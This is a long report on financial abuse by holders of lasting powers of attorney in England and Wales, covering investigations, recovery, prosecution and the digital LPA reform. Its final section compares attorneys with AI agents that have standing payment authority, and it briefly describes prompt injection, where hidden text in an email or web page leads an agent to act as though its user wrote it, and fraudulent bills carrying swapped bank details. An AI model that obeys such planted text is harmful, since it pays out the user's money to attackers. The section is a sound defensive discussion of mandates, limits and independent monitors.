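| Closed investigations leading to court action (13%) | about 390 | 0.4 |

The figure of twelve concerns per 10,000 powers is an unreliable measure of how common financial abuse is. It may be too high because the concerns include complaints about deputies, who are not counted in the 10.6 million powers, and complaints about neglect or medical decisions. Several relatives may also complain about the same attorney, and some complaints are unfounded. But the figure may be too low because unnoticed thefts go unreported and many registered powers are not in use.

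Professional Adviser's *Advisers urged to remain 'alert' as LPA financial misconduct complaints rise* (October 2026) reported that complaints of financial misconduct under LPAs had reached a record of almost 12,000, according to a response to a freedom-of-information request. That is more than three times the number of concerns the OPG accepted, most likely because it counts allegations as they arrive, before the OPG turns most of them away.

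If the 12,000 figure covers the same year, about nine in ten of the 13,183 concerns were financial complaints about LPAs. That share is high but possible, since someone who reports neglect may also report missing money. The share would change if the figure covered a different period or counted each allegation within a concern separately. Either way, the two totals probably overlap heavily, so adding them would count many complaints twice, and neither total measures the number of thefts.

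The number of investigations the OPG accepts has risen over a longer period, though not steadily. *Financial Abuse*, Boyce-Mann's chapter in a practical guide to removing attorneys and deputies, gives 2,089 for 2020/21, when the pandemic limited the OPG's work, and 3,647 for 2023/24. The total has changed little since.

### Nine months of waiting

The OPG took an average of 198 working days, or more than nine months, to conclude an investigation in 2025 to 2026. Its target was 70 working days, and the previous year's average was 138. Stuart has been taking about £2,500 a month, so he could take over £20,000 more during an investigation of that length unless his father's bank or the Court of Protection stopped him. The OPG had 3,224 investigations open at the end of the year, 658 more than a year earlier. It is recruiting investigators and testing AI tools to reduce their administrative work.

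Of the investigations the OPG closed, 13% led to court action and 5% ended in an alternative to court. The other 82% needed no further action, but some of those attorneys may still have done something wrong. The category includes unfounded complaints, problems that the investigation put right, and cases in which the OPG lost its power to act, such as when the donor died.

Comparisons with earlier years need care. The OPG first reported closing 3,465 investigations in 2024 to 2025, but later corrected this to 2,959 because the total included cases it had finished investigating years before. The outcome percentages it published with the old total were also wrong.

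Stuart may also resign. When the OPG is considering applying to remove an attorney, it explains its concerns and tells him that he can step down. His resignation can protect what is left of Harold's savings much faster than a court case. However, the OPG cannot investigate a former attorney, so if Stuart resigns, the only official inquiry into the missing £60,000 may end.

If a case goes to court, the final order comes an average of 161 working days after the investigation ends, or 72 if the OPG used its new procedure for reaching agreement beforehand and the attorney consented. Adding 161 working days to the average investigation gives about seventeen months. This is a rough estimate, because investigations that lead to court are probably longer than average.

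### Getting the money back

The Court of Protection can revoke Stuart's authority and appoint a deputy, but this does not return any money, and the OPG cannot recover it either. In a case described by Lawyer Monthly, an attorney asked the court to approve payments from his father's money. The judge approved many of the gifts but pointed out that the court could not order him to repay the rest. The father's deputy could have brought a separate claim, but there was little point because the son could not afford to pay and the costs would have come from the father's remaining assets.

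The same calculation applies to Harold. If a claim costs £25,000 and Stuart has only £15,000 left, Harold could win and still end up £10,000 worse off. A deputy should therefore find out what Stuart owns before suing him. Harold is more likely to recover the money if Stuart used it to pay off his mortgage than if he spent it on holidays.

A claim over gifts may be uncertain even if the defendant can pay. One American lawyer who acts as a public guardian told Keilitz and colleagues that she settles cases about apparently self-serving gifts unless the power of attorney expressly forbids gifts.

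Unrecoverable losses can be large compared with the cost of care. Miss Buckley was paying her nursing home £985 a week from her own funds, according to the Court of Protection's judgment. The roughly £131,000 that her niece misused would have paid for about two and a half years there.

When a donor dies, the right to pursue the money passes to whoever administers the estate. Mondaq's *Recovering assets from a former attorney after the donor's death* explains that this person can demand an account from the former attorney, who must usually restore any payment he can't justify as being in the donor's interest. If he took control of belongings without proper authority, the estate can claim them or their value.

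This works poorly if Harold's will names Stuart as executor. The Office of the Public Guardian's *What to do if OPG can't investigate your concerns* suggests applying for a caveat, a formal warning that can stop an executor from taking up the role straight away. The guide also advises telling the bank about the death so it can freeze the accounts. A caveat would give Carol time to challenge Stuart's appointment, but someone would still have to pay for the claim against him.

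Recovery is more realistic when the wrongdoer is a business. Legal Futures' *Irwin Mitchell's dilemma* (October 2026) reported that the law firm faced payouts to 261 Court of Protection clients after a finding that its trust corporation had broken the rule against self-dealing. A national law firm has the money to repay its clients and good records of who they are, while a son who has spent his father's savings may have no money left and no records of what he took.

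### What a prosecutor must prove

Stuart may also have committed a crime. Before 2007, prosecutors in England and Wales mostly had to fit such cases into the law of theft or deception, which was awkward because an attorney has permission to move the money. Section 4 of the Fraud Act 2006, headed *Fraud by abuse of position*, created an offence that suits them better. The prosecution has to prove that:

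1. the defendant held a position in which he was expected to safeguard another person's financial interests, or not to act against them;
2. he abused that position;
3. he did so dishonestly;
4. he intended to make a gain for himself or someone else, or to cause a loss or the risk of one.

An attorney clearly holds such a position. According to the official notes to the Act, *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), the relationship can also arise within a family, so a daughter who uses her mother's bank card without a power of attorney may be covered too. The abuse can be a failure to act, and the prosecution does not have to show that anyone gained or lost anything. The maximum sentence is ten years.

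Dishonesty is usually the difficult part to prove. Under the test in the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Fraud Act 2006*, the jury first decides what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, and then whether his conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. He need not have realised that they would consider it dishonest.

Boyce-Mann lists excuses she has heard from attorneys and deputies, including "It will all be mine soon anyway". Under this test, that excuse should not help Stuart much, because he knew the money still belonged to his father. A claim that Harold told him to take the money is harder to answer. If Stuart honestly believed that his father had capacity and wanted him to have it, a jury might well acquit him, and Harold may be the only person who could contradict him.

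Missing records count against an attorney in the Court of Protection, but they leave room for doubt in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove dishonesty beyond reasonable doubt. In one Court of Protection case reported by Wrigleys, a son wrote that he could not specifically account for most of £90,050 of his mother's money but was sure he had spent it on his own family's living costs. In another, described on the legal blog suesspiciousminds, an attorney had kept no accounts and could not explain how he had spent £29,489, and the judge revoked his power. The son's written admission would be much more useful to a prosecutor than the missing paperwork.

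Two narrower rules can also make a case harder to prosecute. The prosecution cannot compel the defendant's spouse or civil partner to give evidence in a Fraud Act case, so Stuart's wife could refuse to testify even if she knew where the money went. Section 4 covers only people who hold the position when they commit the abuse. If Stuart kept using his father's account after his authority had ended, prosecutors might have to charge him with a different offence, such as fraud by false representation.

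### "A civil matter"

Few cases reach a jury. Paul Smith, who once coordinated police investigations involving vulnerable adults, told Boyce-Mann in an interview that few detectives work on financial abuse and that the uniformed officers who handle most cases very often write them off as civil matters. He attributed this to a lack of training, victims' fluctuating capacity, and victims who did not agree to take the case further. This is one man's experience, but it fits the low level of police action that Dalley and colleagues found in one London borough.

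The police have some basis for this response. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors not to use the criminal law to settle a real dispute over who owns property, and to wait until a civil court has decided. That advice could apply if Stuart produced a letter in which Harold, while still well, had promised him the money. It should not apply merely because Stuart holds a power of attorney. The same guidance lists an attorney taking excessive sums for his own use as an example of conduct that can be fraud.

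Victims often don't want a prosecution. Boyce-Mann says some refuse to give evidence because they fear being abandoned. If Stuart is Harold's only regular visitor, Harold has a good reason to protect him, whatever he thinks about the money. Harold may also be unable to give a clear statement.

Harold's dementia therefore brings his case within the OPG's powers but makes it harder to prosecute. If a donor still has capacity, the OPG cannot investigate, but she can give the police a statement herself. One of the successful prosecutions Boyce-Mann describes was of the nephew who took around £600,000 from his aunt. She still had capacity and raised the alarm when she found out that nobody was paying her care-home fees. In August 2024 a court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison.

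In another case, a grandfather with dementia had made his granddaughter his attorney, and was later found living in squalor in a hotel room with 16p in his bank account. The granddaughter accepted a police caution for fraud, and the case ended without a trial.

### Police reports and convictions

The best recent police figures cover fraud by abuse of position in the financial year 2025/26. Report Fraud's *Trusted family members, friends, and carers stole £51 million from pensioners*, published by the City of London Police in September 2026, gives 3,812 reports and losses of £93.8 million, of which people aged 70 and over lost £51 million. Dementia Community's *People with dementia amongst those targeted in £93m fraud losses* mistakenly attributes the whole £93.8 million to older and vulnerable people. The offence also covers other cases, such as employees stealing from their employers, so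 many of the victims may be neither older nor vulnerable.

The police also counted 764 reports about powers of attorney, with losses of £34.6 million. They made up a fifth of all the reports but more than a third of the losses. The average loss was about £45,000, compared with about £19,000 for the other reports, probably because an attorney can reach more of the victim's money and take it for longer. The £34.6 million partly overlaps with the £51 million, since many of the victims were elderly.

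People reported these losses, but a court has not confirmed them. It is unclear how many of the 764 reports concern attorneys who had also been reported to the OPG.

Nobody seems to publish the number of attorneys convicted each year. The Ministry of Justice counts prosecutions and convictions under the Fraud Act, but when an MP asked about procurement fraud, a minister replied that the central database does not record that kind of detail, according to Parallel Parliament. A total for section 4 of the Act, which covers fraud by abuse of position, would likewise not separate attorneys from dishonest carers and employees.

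Few frauds of any kind lead to a conviction. Gonçalves reports in *Only one in 700 scams results in a fraud conviction* that England and Wales had more than 3.7 million incidents of fraud in 2019 and 5,234 convictions under the Fraud Act. People reported 743,380 of those incidents, which works out at about one conviction for every 140 reports. At that rate, the 764 reports about powers of attorney would lead to five or six convictions. The true number could well be higher, because the police know who the attorney is, whereas many scammers are anonymous and abroad.

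American records have similar gaps. Keilitz and colleagues found in 2013 that most criminal justice agencies did not separate financial crimes against older people from those against other adults, or record whether the offender had used a power of attorney. Georgia has since come closer to linking complaints with charges. *Benefits Trafficking* reports that Georgia's adult protective services documented 26,254 reports of abuse, neglect and exploitation in the 2022 fiscal year, and that the state's bureau of investigation collects data on the resulting criminal charges. But a single total for all these offences would not show what happened to people who held a power of attorney.

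### The Los Angeles forensic center

The most encouraging evidence on prosecution comes from Los Angeles County, where an elder abuse forensic center brought together adult protective services, police, prosecutors, doctors and other specialists to work on difficult cases. In a 2013 study, Navarro and colleagues matched each of 237 financial exploitation cases that the center had handled between 2007 and 2009 with a similar case that adult protective services had handled in the usual way.

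Prosecutors received 22% of the center's cases for review, compared with 3% of the others (51 cases and 7 cases). Once prosecutors had a case, they filed charges at similar rates in both groups, and similar proportions ended in a guilty plea or conviction. The center's main contribution seems to have been getting cases to prosecutors in a form they could use. For example, a doctor on a team can document the victim's capacity, and an accountant can trace the money.

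An important weakness of the study is that staff chose which cases to refer to the center and may have picked those that already looked suitable for prosecution. Matching can account for recorded differences such as the victim's age, but not for a caseworker's hunch that the evidence was strong. The study also measured prosecutions rather than money returned, and it covered all financial exploitation of older people, not just abuse under powers of attorney.

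*Elder Abuse Multidisciplinary Teams* (Gassoumis, Galdamez and colleagues, 2020) identified 324 similar teams in the United States, about nine in ten of which handled financial exploitation. Only 26 of the 91 teams it examined more closely strongly resembled the forensic center model, so the Los Angeles results may not apply to the rest. *A Scoping Review of Financial Elder Exploitation Interventions* (Skees, 2021) still found that little was known about what works against financial exploitation.

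### Would tougher prosecution help?

The case for prosecuting more attorneys is that a dishonest one currently risks little. If caught, he may lose a role he no longer needs and keep money that nobody can recover. Prosecution could increase the risk, and a criminal court can also order compensation without the victim funding a separate claim. Publicity about convictions might reach relatives who think a future inheritance is already theirs.

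The usual objection, which Keilitz and colleagues also raise, is that honest relatives would refuse to serve for fear of unfounded accusations. Because dishonesty must be proved, a careless but honest daughter is well protected against conviction, but she could still face a long investigation started by a brother who resents her. The OPG closed about 2,450 investigations last year with no further action, and many of the attorneys involved had probably spent months under suspicion.

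Faster investigations would therefore help more than longer sentences. The ten-year maximum is already severe, and very few attorneys seem to reach a court that could impose it. Faster investigations would clear honest relatives sooner and stop thieves while there was still money to protect. It would also help to let the OPG finish an investigation after an attorney steps down, so that Stuart could not end the inquiry by resigning.

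Prosecutors should also consider what a conviction would do for the victim. If Stuart took £60,000, lied about it and still has a house, there is a strong case for prosecuting him and pursuing the money. If he took £3,000, has admitted it and is repaying his father, Harold, every month, then after a prosecution Stuart might lose his job and Harold his only visitor. Removing Stuart as attorney and making him keep up the repayments would probably serve Harold better.

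## Digital lasting powers of attorney, 2021 to 2026

Victims seldom recover money that an attorney has stolen, so there is a strong case for stopping bad LPAs before they take effect. Since 2021 the government has been planning a service for England and Wales that would check people's identities and let them make an LPA entirely online. Parliament passed the necessary Act in 2023, but most of it is still not in force in December 2026.

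### Why the government consulted

Donors can fill in the form on a website, but they must then print it, get everybody to sign in the right order and post it to the OPG. In July 2021, a Ministry of Justice consultation described the paperwork and errors this process caused. In 2019/20 the OPG received about 19 million sheets of paper and sent out about as many. Around 15% of LPAs, or 140,000, had errors that prevented registration. People could correct nearly half of these by signing some sections again, but for the rest the donor had to start again and pay another fee, which was impossible if the donor had since lost capacity.

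Most of the errors were in signing and witnessing. Mistakes appeared in 19% of LPAs from members of the public, compared with 6% of those from solicitors. An unpublished OPG study from 2016 estimated that online submission could remove up to 97% of errors. That is plausible, since a website can block the next step until the right person has signed.

The other problem was that the OPG never meets the people named in an LPA or asks them for identity documents, although some donors told researchers they remembered providing them. Solicitors have to verify their own clients, but only 11% of those surveyed checked the attorneys as well. A forger could therefore fill in an LPA in a neighbour's name, invent a certificate provider and hope to intercept the OPG's letter to the neighbour.

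### The responses and what the ministry dropped

The consultation drew 313 responses, 123 of them from members of the public. The Ministry of Justice announced its decisions in May 2022.

| Proposal | Response | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the human witness with technology | 27% positive, 45% negative | Keep investigating |
| Send every LPA for registration as soon as everyone has signed | 67% would not delay registration anyway; 28% would | Undecided |
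| Make everyone pass the same fixed checks, including identity | 72% positive | Adopt for donors and certificate providers; undecided for attorneys |
| Send all objections to the OPG, and let anyone object | Mostly in favour | Adopt |
| Change when people can object and shorten the wait | Keep a period for objections | Keep a waiting period, length undecided |
| Add an urgent service | A significant minority in favour | Drop |
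| Connect solicitors' software to the service, or make them use it | Largely against compulsion | Connect it, but keep compulsion possible |

A campaign, mostly by solicitors, supplied 37 nearly identical responses, all against replacing the witness. The gap between opposition and support is much narrower without them, with 37% of respondents opposed and 31% in favour.

Witnessing by video was even less popular, with 58% against. Respondents feared it would make coercion easier. A camera can show a woman signing without showing her son sitting behind the laptop. A witness in the room might notice him, but the law only requires a witness to confirm the signature. The ministry did not pursue video witnessing, partly because an LPA needs more signatures than a will and the calls would be hard to arrange.

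The ministry chose instead to look at strengthening the certificate provider's role. It called the fact that the provider does not have to be present when the donor signs an "oddity", and said it would investigate making the provider the witness to her signature. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, argued that a provider has to ask the donor questions and cannot simply presume that she has capacity. The ministry agreed, and said it was considering set questions. It also promised providers a way to raise concerns directly with the OPG, which could matter a good deal because refusals to certify currently go unrecorded.

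Some respondents wanted protections against dishonest attorneys, but the ministry declined to add most of them. It rejected criminal-record checks because a donor with mental capacity is entitled to choose an attorney whom others would think unsuitable. That is a good reason not to ban people with convictions from acting as attorneys, but a weaker reason not to tell the donor about the convictions. The OPG could tell the donor about a recent fraud conviction and let her decide, though this would raise privacy problems.

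The ministry also decided against compulsory security bonds like those that deputies usually provide. Few companies sold them for LPAs, and a legal requirement would have made about 485,000 donors a year buy from those few. The OPG will tell donors that bonds exist.

### What the 2023 Act changes

A backbencher introduced the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* as a private member's bill, with the government's support. Officials wrote the Ministry of Justice's *Powers of Attorney Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023). Nearly all the Act's changes to LPAs are in a schedule that amends the Mental Capacity Act, and much of the detail is left to later regulations made by ministers.

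| Subject | What the Act provides | What regulations must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and paper routes | The donor can apply before everyone has signed, and the OPG helps to get the LPA completed | How people sign on each route, what the OPG does to help, and when the fee is due |
| Identity | The OPG must refuse an LPA that fails a required check, unless the court orders registration | Who must prove their identity, and how |
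| Applying | Only the donor can apply | Any special treatment of LPAs that people have already signed |
| Notice | The OPG notifies the donor, the attorneys and anyone she named | Nothing essential |
| Objections | Anyone can object to the OPG | The permitted grounds, and when outsiders can start objecting |
| Proof | The electronic record is sufficient proof of an LPA's contents throughout the UK | Which documents from the OPG also count as proof |

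The Act therefore does not itself create a website or require anyone to show a passport. Ministers could decide to check the identity of donors and certificate providers but not attorneys. The ministry leaned towards this in 2022, reasoning that banks already check attorneys when they use the power.

Under the present rules, an attorney can register an LPA years after it was signed, when the donor may no longer remember it. The Act ends this by letting only the donor apply. But if a donor signs in March and has a severe stroke in April, before applying, her family will presumably need a deputy even though she had chosen an attorney. The OPG estimated in 2021 that 80,000 LPAs were still unregistered more than 200 days after signing. Unless the regulations make an exception for documents like these, some donors will lose a power they thought was in place.

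Once the OPG takes over sending the notices, the donor will be able to ask it not to notify someone she named, but only if special circumstances justify it. This could help a donor who has since become afraid of that person, but a son could also use it by persuading his mother to leave out his sister, so the OPG would need to ask why.

The changes to objections may do more against abuse than the identity check. Suppose Maureen applies to register an LPA in favour of her son Keith, and her daughter Tessa, whom Maureen named as a person to notify, believes that he pressured her into it. At present Tessa has to apply to the Court of Protection. Under the Act:

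1. Tessa sends her objection and evidence to the OPG.
2. If no evidence reasonably supports the objection, it does not stop the registration.
3. If some evidence does, the OPG must refuse to register the LPA unless the court orders it to.
4. Maureen or Keith, rather than Tessa, then has to go to court.

This makes it easier to challenge a bad LPA, but it also lets a resentful relative with one plausible document delay a good one.

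People whom the LPA does not name, such as a neighbour or a council's social worker, would be able to object in much the same way. The OPG already hears from such people, although the law sets out no clear procedure for them. In 2019/20 their objections led to 227 investigations, 48 of them prompted by local authorities. The OPG referred 115 of the 227 to the court, which suggests that many of the objections had substance.

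An outsider's objection counts only if it comes after the OPG first learns that the donor intends to apply. The explanatory notes expect this to be when she opens an online account or requests a paper form. A council that has worried about Maureen for years therefore could not use this provision to lodge the kind of advance warning that the ministry had considered.

### Where the reform stands in December 2026

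Only a minor part of the Act has changed anything so far. Since 18 November 2023, section 2 has let chartered legal executives, who are qualified lawyers but not solicitors, certify copies of powers of attorney. This is convenient for their clients but has little to do with digital LPAs.

The rest will take effect only when the Lord Chancellor makes regulations. The official text of the *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* still showed those provisions as not in force on 1 May 2026, and no later regulations appear to have changed that. In July the Office of the Public Guardian said it was still working with the ministry on the service's design and the legislative changes needed before live testing could begin. It added that a service with millions of users needed time.

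Other forecasts were too optimistic. Ridley-Hughes and Hayton, in *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, expected the Act's remaining provisions to be in force in early 2026. At the end of June 2026, Resolver told consumers in *The Government is changing how Powers of Attorney work* that major changes were coming that year. People making an LPA still sign on paper, and the OPG still does not check their identity.

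Slow registration has become a weaker argument for the new service. Registration took 20 weeks when Heald and O'Connell wrote about the Act and now takes about nine, although the OPG receives far more applications than in 2021. However, the gap in identity checks that the ministry described five years ago remains.

A later private member's bill, also called the Powers of Attorney Bill, would have placed duties on banks and care homes, but it has not become law. Lewis Nedas' *Reforming Lasting Powers of Attorney in the UK* describes it as awaiting regulations to launch the digital system. That seems to confuse it with the 2023 Act, because a bill has no legal effect until Parliament passes it. The bill addressed a gap in the Act, which makes an LPA easier to prove but does not penalise banks that turn away an honest attorney or require banks to question a suspicious withdrawal.

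### Checking an LPA with an access code

Banks can already check a registered LPA online. The OPG launched the service for this, "Use a lasting power of attorney", in July 2020, and it doesn't depend on the 2023 Act. The donor or an attorney adds the LPA to an online account and creates an access code, which the bank enters in a companion service, "View an LPA", to see the OPG's current record.

This partly solves the old problem that a revoked power looks the same as a valid one. After a donor revoked her LPA and the OPG cancelled the registration, her former attorney could still show a bank his paper copy months later. A bank that checked the online record instead would see that the LPA was no longer valid.

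The check has two weaknesses. First, the record does not show a revocation that is still in the post, as in Margaret's case. Second, the bank has to repeat the check to learn of later changes. If it checked the record in 2024 and has relied on its own file since, that file is no more reliable than an old photocopy. A bank could reduce this risk by asking for a new code before any unusually large payment.

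People had added 125,000 LPAs to the service by May 2021. In 2025 to 2026, 85% of users were satisfied with it, but this figure does not measure how many invalid powers the service has exposed.

A few solicitors told the ministry's researchers that they had become more cautious in advising clients when to register since the service launched, because they did not want to transfer power to the attorney too soon. The ministry calls this a misconception, since an attorney needs the donor's permission to act while the donor has capacity. The ministry is right about the law, but a bank looking at a valid record cannot see whether the donor gave permission.

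### What identity checks can and cannot stop

The ministry's consultation presented identity checks as the missing part of the protection at signing, alongside the witness and the certificate provider.

An identity check should stop most forgers, because they would need the donor's documents and perhaps have to match her face. There seems to be no published count of forged LPAs, so nobody can say how much abuse this would prevent. Most of the abuse in the court cases involved relatives whom the donor had in fact appointed. Miss Buckley's niece could have passed any identity check, and so could Keith, whether he is bullying his mother now or will start stealing from her in five years. The fraudster in the case that Rose reported had changed his name, so a check might simply have confirmed his identity as Robert Cornford. The ministry accepted in 2021 that it could not eliminate fraud and abuse.

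An online system could still produce useful evidence of pressure. The consultation suggested recording the time, location and device for each electronic signature. If Maureen, Keith and the certificate provider all signed on one laptop within four minutes, the OPG would have a reason to telephone Maureen. There may be an innocent explanation, for example that only Keith owns a computer, but with a paper form the OPG would not have known to ask.

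A digital process also carries risks for donors who don't use computers. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Society warned that five million people over 55 had no internet access, and that many people with learning difficulties, brain injuries or degenerative conditions would need a paper process. The ministry replied that the paper process would stay, and that it would consider other ways for people without a passport or driving licence to prove their identity, such as an interview with someone who can vouch for them.

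Keeping the paper form helps donors who can't go online, but some donors will apply online with a relative's help, and that relative will often be the intended attorney. If Keith sets up an account for his mother, Maureen, with his own email address and telephone number, the OPG's messages to her will go to him. He would need her for the identity check, but perhaps only for a few minutes. The OPG could guard against this by also posting a letter to every donor's home, which would cost little and give Maureen a chance to object.

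The paper route also has to be as strict as the digital one, or forgers will use paper. The consultation described a similar loophole in old forms. If identity checks applied only to new LPAs, a forger could fill in an older form, backdate it and send it in. The ministry proposed letting people register genuine old LPAs but making them prove their identity when they apply.

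## What the safeguards suggest for AI agents with standing authority, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by using websites, email and other software. Its user can approve each action or give it a standing grant, which is authority to act repeatedly without asking again. For example, she might let an agent read her email, pay her bills and sign up for services for six months. Like the donor of a lasting power of attorney, she may not notice a bad payment until long after it has gone through.

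### Who has compared agents with attorneys

Legal scholars have mostly compared AI agents with human representatives in general rather than with attorneys under a durable power. They start from the law of agency, the common-law rules for anyone who acts on another person's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses these rules and the economics of delegation to identify three problems. The user doesn't know enough about what the agent is doing, she leaves it room for judgement, and she can't be sure it will serve her interests. Kolt adds that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on software that acts at superhuman speed and scale.

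*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying agency law directly to software, and uses it instead as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers how the same law could inform how models are trained to behave, without proposing to make agents legal persons. A later review, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), points out that this writing relies heavily on the common law and leaves out other legal systems. The omission matters because some of the strictest checks on attorneys, such as Switzerland's assessment of their suitability, come from civil-law countries.

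Engineers have designed ways for an agent to prove its authority. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) discuss apparent authority, the doctrine under which Mr Nunn had to pay for his wife's boots. They argue that a shop has less need to rely on appearances if it can verify what a user has authorised. Their legal discussion does not cover powers of attorney, but Vattaparambil Sudarsan, Schelén and Bodin, engineers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, used the name in a scheme for connected devices. An owner signs a digital "power of attorney" that lets a device act for her for a limited time, even while she is offline.

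None of these works tests the safeguards for attorneys on AI agents, so any lesson from the human record is an inference.

### Where the comparison holds

AI agents most resemble financial attorneys in having broad authority and an inattentive principal. An agent that can read email and pay bills can do much of what a financial attorney does, and its user delegated these tasks so that she could stop thinking about them.

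Other people can't see the limits a user has set on her AI agent. South and colleagues describe a medical portal that grants an agent a doctor's full access because the log-in doesn't show that the agent can only read text. The agent misses a video in the patient's file, and the doctor relies on its incomplete diagnosis. A bank has a similar problem when it holds an old photocopy of a power of attorney, which may not show later changes.

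A busy user can still read her statements and dismiss the agent, which a donor with advanced dementia cannot do. But if the user later develops dementia, the software may go on paying whoever it paid before, working much like a durable power of attorney that nobody certified or registered.

### Where it fails

An AI agent has no money and no legal personality. A principal can sue a nephew who abuses a power of attorney, and a prosecutor can charge him, but software can't be sued or charged. The user has to find a company or a person to hold responsible, or bear the loss herself.

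The user may even have to pay somebody else for her agent's mistake. A judge held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, because the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital systems. South and colleagues use the case to show that companies may be liable for what their agents do. A court might apply the same reasoning to a user whose agent orders the wrong thing.

Agents can also act much faster than attorneys. Stuart, the son in the earlier example, took two years to remove £60,000 from his father's savings. An agent with the same access could send it all to a fraudster in an afternoon, so an annual account would do almost nothing to stop it.

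Two copies of the same AI model make poor co-attorneys because they are likely to share its weaknesses. An email that fools one copy will probably fool the other, whereas two human co-attorneys might disagree about it.

Software can log every message and payment automatically, which gives it an advantage over the many attorneys in the court cases who could not explain where the money went. But someone still has to read the log, and even a complete one can't show whether a purchase was a good idea.

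Finally, an AI agent doesn't expect an inheritance or resent a sibling, as a human attorney might. It is more likely to cause harm by misunderstanding an instruction or being tricked. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides text in a web page or email, and the agent follows it as though its user had written it. The nearest human equivalent is an honest but gullible attorney. The threat of prison wouldn't deter an agent, but a check that works even against a dishonest attorney should also catch many honest mistakes.

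### Delegation tokens and payment mandates

South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people connect, say, a calendar app to an airline account without sharing their password. It already allows access to continue while the user is away. They add a way to identify the agent and prove what it may do:

1. The user logs in with an identity provider such as Google, which issues a token identifying her.
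2. She registers the agent, which gets an identity token of its own.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both identities and sets out the agent's permissions. It should also say when the authority expires or where a company can check whether she has revoked it.
4. A company verifies all this before it lets the agent in.

Giving an agent an identity separate from its user's matters for the same reason a bank should know when a daughter is using her mother's account. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for controlling what agents can access, also says that agents should not impersonate their users.

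Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies similar ideas to shopping. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops log-in standards, are now continuing the work of standardising it. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, writes that today's payment systems are designed for a human who is present at checkout and offer limited support for delegating authority to software.

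If the user will be away, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has her sign a "mandate" in advance. The agent drafts the limits, and a separate screen shows them to her for approval. That screen must run on ordinary code rather than a language model, because the specification treats the agent as "a potential attacker". When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a final version of the mandate. The merchant and the payment companies check this version against her limits, then return signed receipts.

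The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and the authorization in its published sample expires after one hour. Under the American model act, a power of attorney has no expiry date by default. A short expiry is a sensible default for buying shoes, but it works less well for an agent that has to pay the gas bill every month.

### An agent with a £2,000 monthly limit

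Suppose Nadia is going abroad for six months. She gives an AI agent access to her email and lets it pay her bills and sign up for services, spending up to £2,000 a month. Her regular bills come to about £1,400. The table sets out seven safeguards she could borrow from powers of attorney.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence from human attorneys |
|---|---|---|
| Check at the grant | Nadia misunderstands what she has authorised | Courts have cancelled LPAs over worthless certificates, but nobody counts the bad LPAs that the check stops |
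| Live register | A company relies on authority that has ended | Registers expose cancelled powers, but no study isolates their effect on abuse |
| Narrow trigger | The agent acts when she doesn't need it to | Springing powers postpone access, but often delay honest families too |
| Reconciled accounts | Nobody notices or can explain a payment | Missing accounts featured in at least 12 of 34 court cases; the effect of compulsory accounts is unknown |
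| Independent monitor | Only the agent sees the whole pattern | New York allows monitors, but there is no known study of their effect on losses |
| Payment hold | Money leaves before anyone can question it | Reports of exploitation fell in American states that allowed holds, though the study did not separate out attorneys |
| Revocation | The agent goes on acting after she dismisses it | Case law since the 1870s shows the problem, and the usual rules put much of the loss on the principal |

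Only the payment hold has reasonably good evidence that it reduces exploitation. The case for the others rests mainly on how they work.

When a user grants authority, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of what to buy and the user to confirm it, for example with a fingerprint. This is a better check than the one made by KA's certificate provider, who only asked KA whether she was happy. But Nadia could still approve a summary without seeing what follows from it. The screen should show her that £2,000 a month for six months is £12,000. It should also include a question about contracts, because a limit on payments does not limit promises to pay. A 24-month broadband contract at £60 a month would use only £60 of the first month's allowance but commit her to £1,440.

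Even the £2,000 monthly limit is hard to express in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, because the budget is a total for the life of the mandate and does not reset each month. The "monthly" setting limits how often the agent can pay, so it doesn't help Nadia, who has more than one bill. She would need a new £2,000 mandate each month. That would at least make her look at the arrangement regularly, unless she got into the habit of approving it unread, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue".

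Several copies of the agent could also break the limit accidentally. Suppose the agent has spent £1,500 of a £2,000 monthly limit, and two copies each check the balance and find £500 left. Each pays a £400 bill, and the total reaches £2,300. Under AP2, an agent is not supposed to reuse a mandate until it receives confirmation that the previous attempt failed, but a faulty agent might reuse it anyway. *Provable Authority*, a proposal published in October 2026, would reserve the money against the limit before allowing a payment, so the second copy would find only £100 available.

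A company that checked Nadia's authority in January should check again before it takes money in April. *Provable Authority* requires a fresh check of a live register each time someone relies on the authority, and uses the same register for human staff and AI agents. This would stop a bank from relying on its own old copy of an LPA. However, South and colleagues warn that an identity provider handling every check could see which companies an agent deals with and build a detailed profile of the agent's user.

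Unlike someone signing a springing power, Nadia can choose conditions that a computer can check before her AI agent pays a bill. For example, the agent may pay only companies on her list, and only if the bill is within 20% of the last one. The list should include each company's bank details, because if the agent takes them from an email, a fraudster can send a convincing gas bill with his own account number on it.

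**Reconciled accounts.** Once a week, a program could compare the agent's log with Nadia's bank statement and the receipts. The merchant and the payment processor sign AP2's receipts, so the agent can't invent them, but the specification leaves others to decide how long to keep them and how to retrieve them. A genuine receipt doesn't prove that Nadia needed the purchase, just as Neil's receipt didn't prove that his aunt had the armchair. Nadia should get a short list of anything new, such as a second insurance policy for the same flat.

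Nadia could make her friend Omar an independent monitor, with read-only access to the statements and alerts about new contracts. Omar can't keep up with an agent that acts in seconds, so Nadia would also need software that checks payments as they happen. The software should not be able to spend money, and should preferably use a different model from the agent's. Omar and the software should each have a source of information besides the agent.

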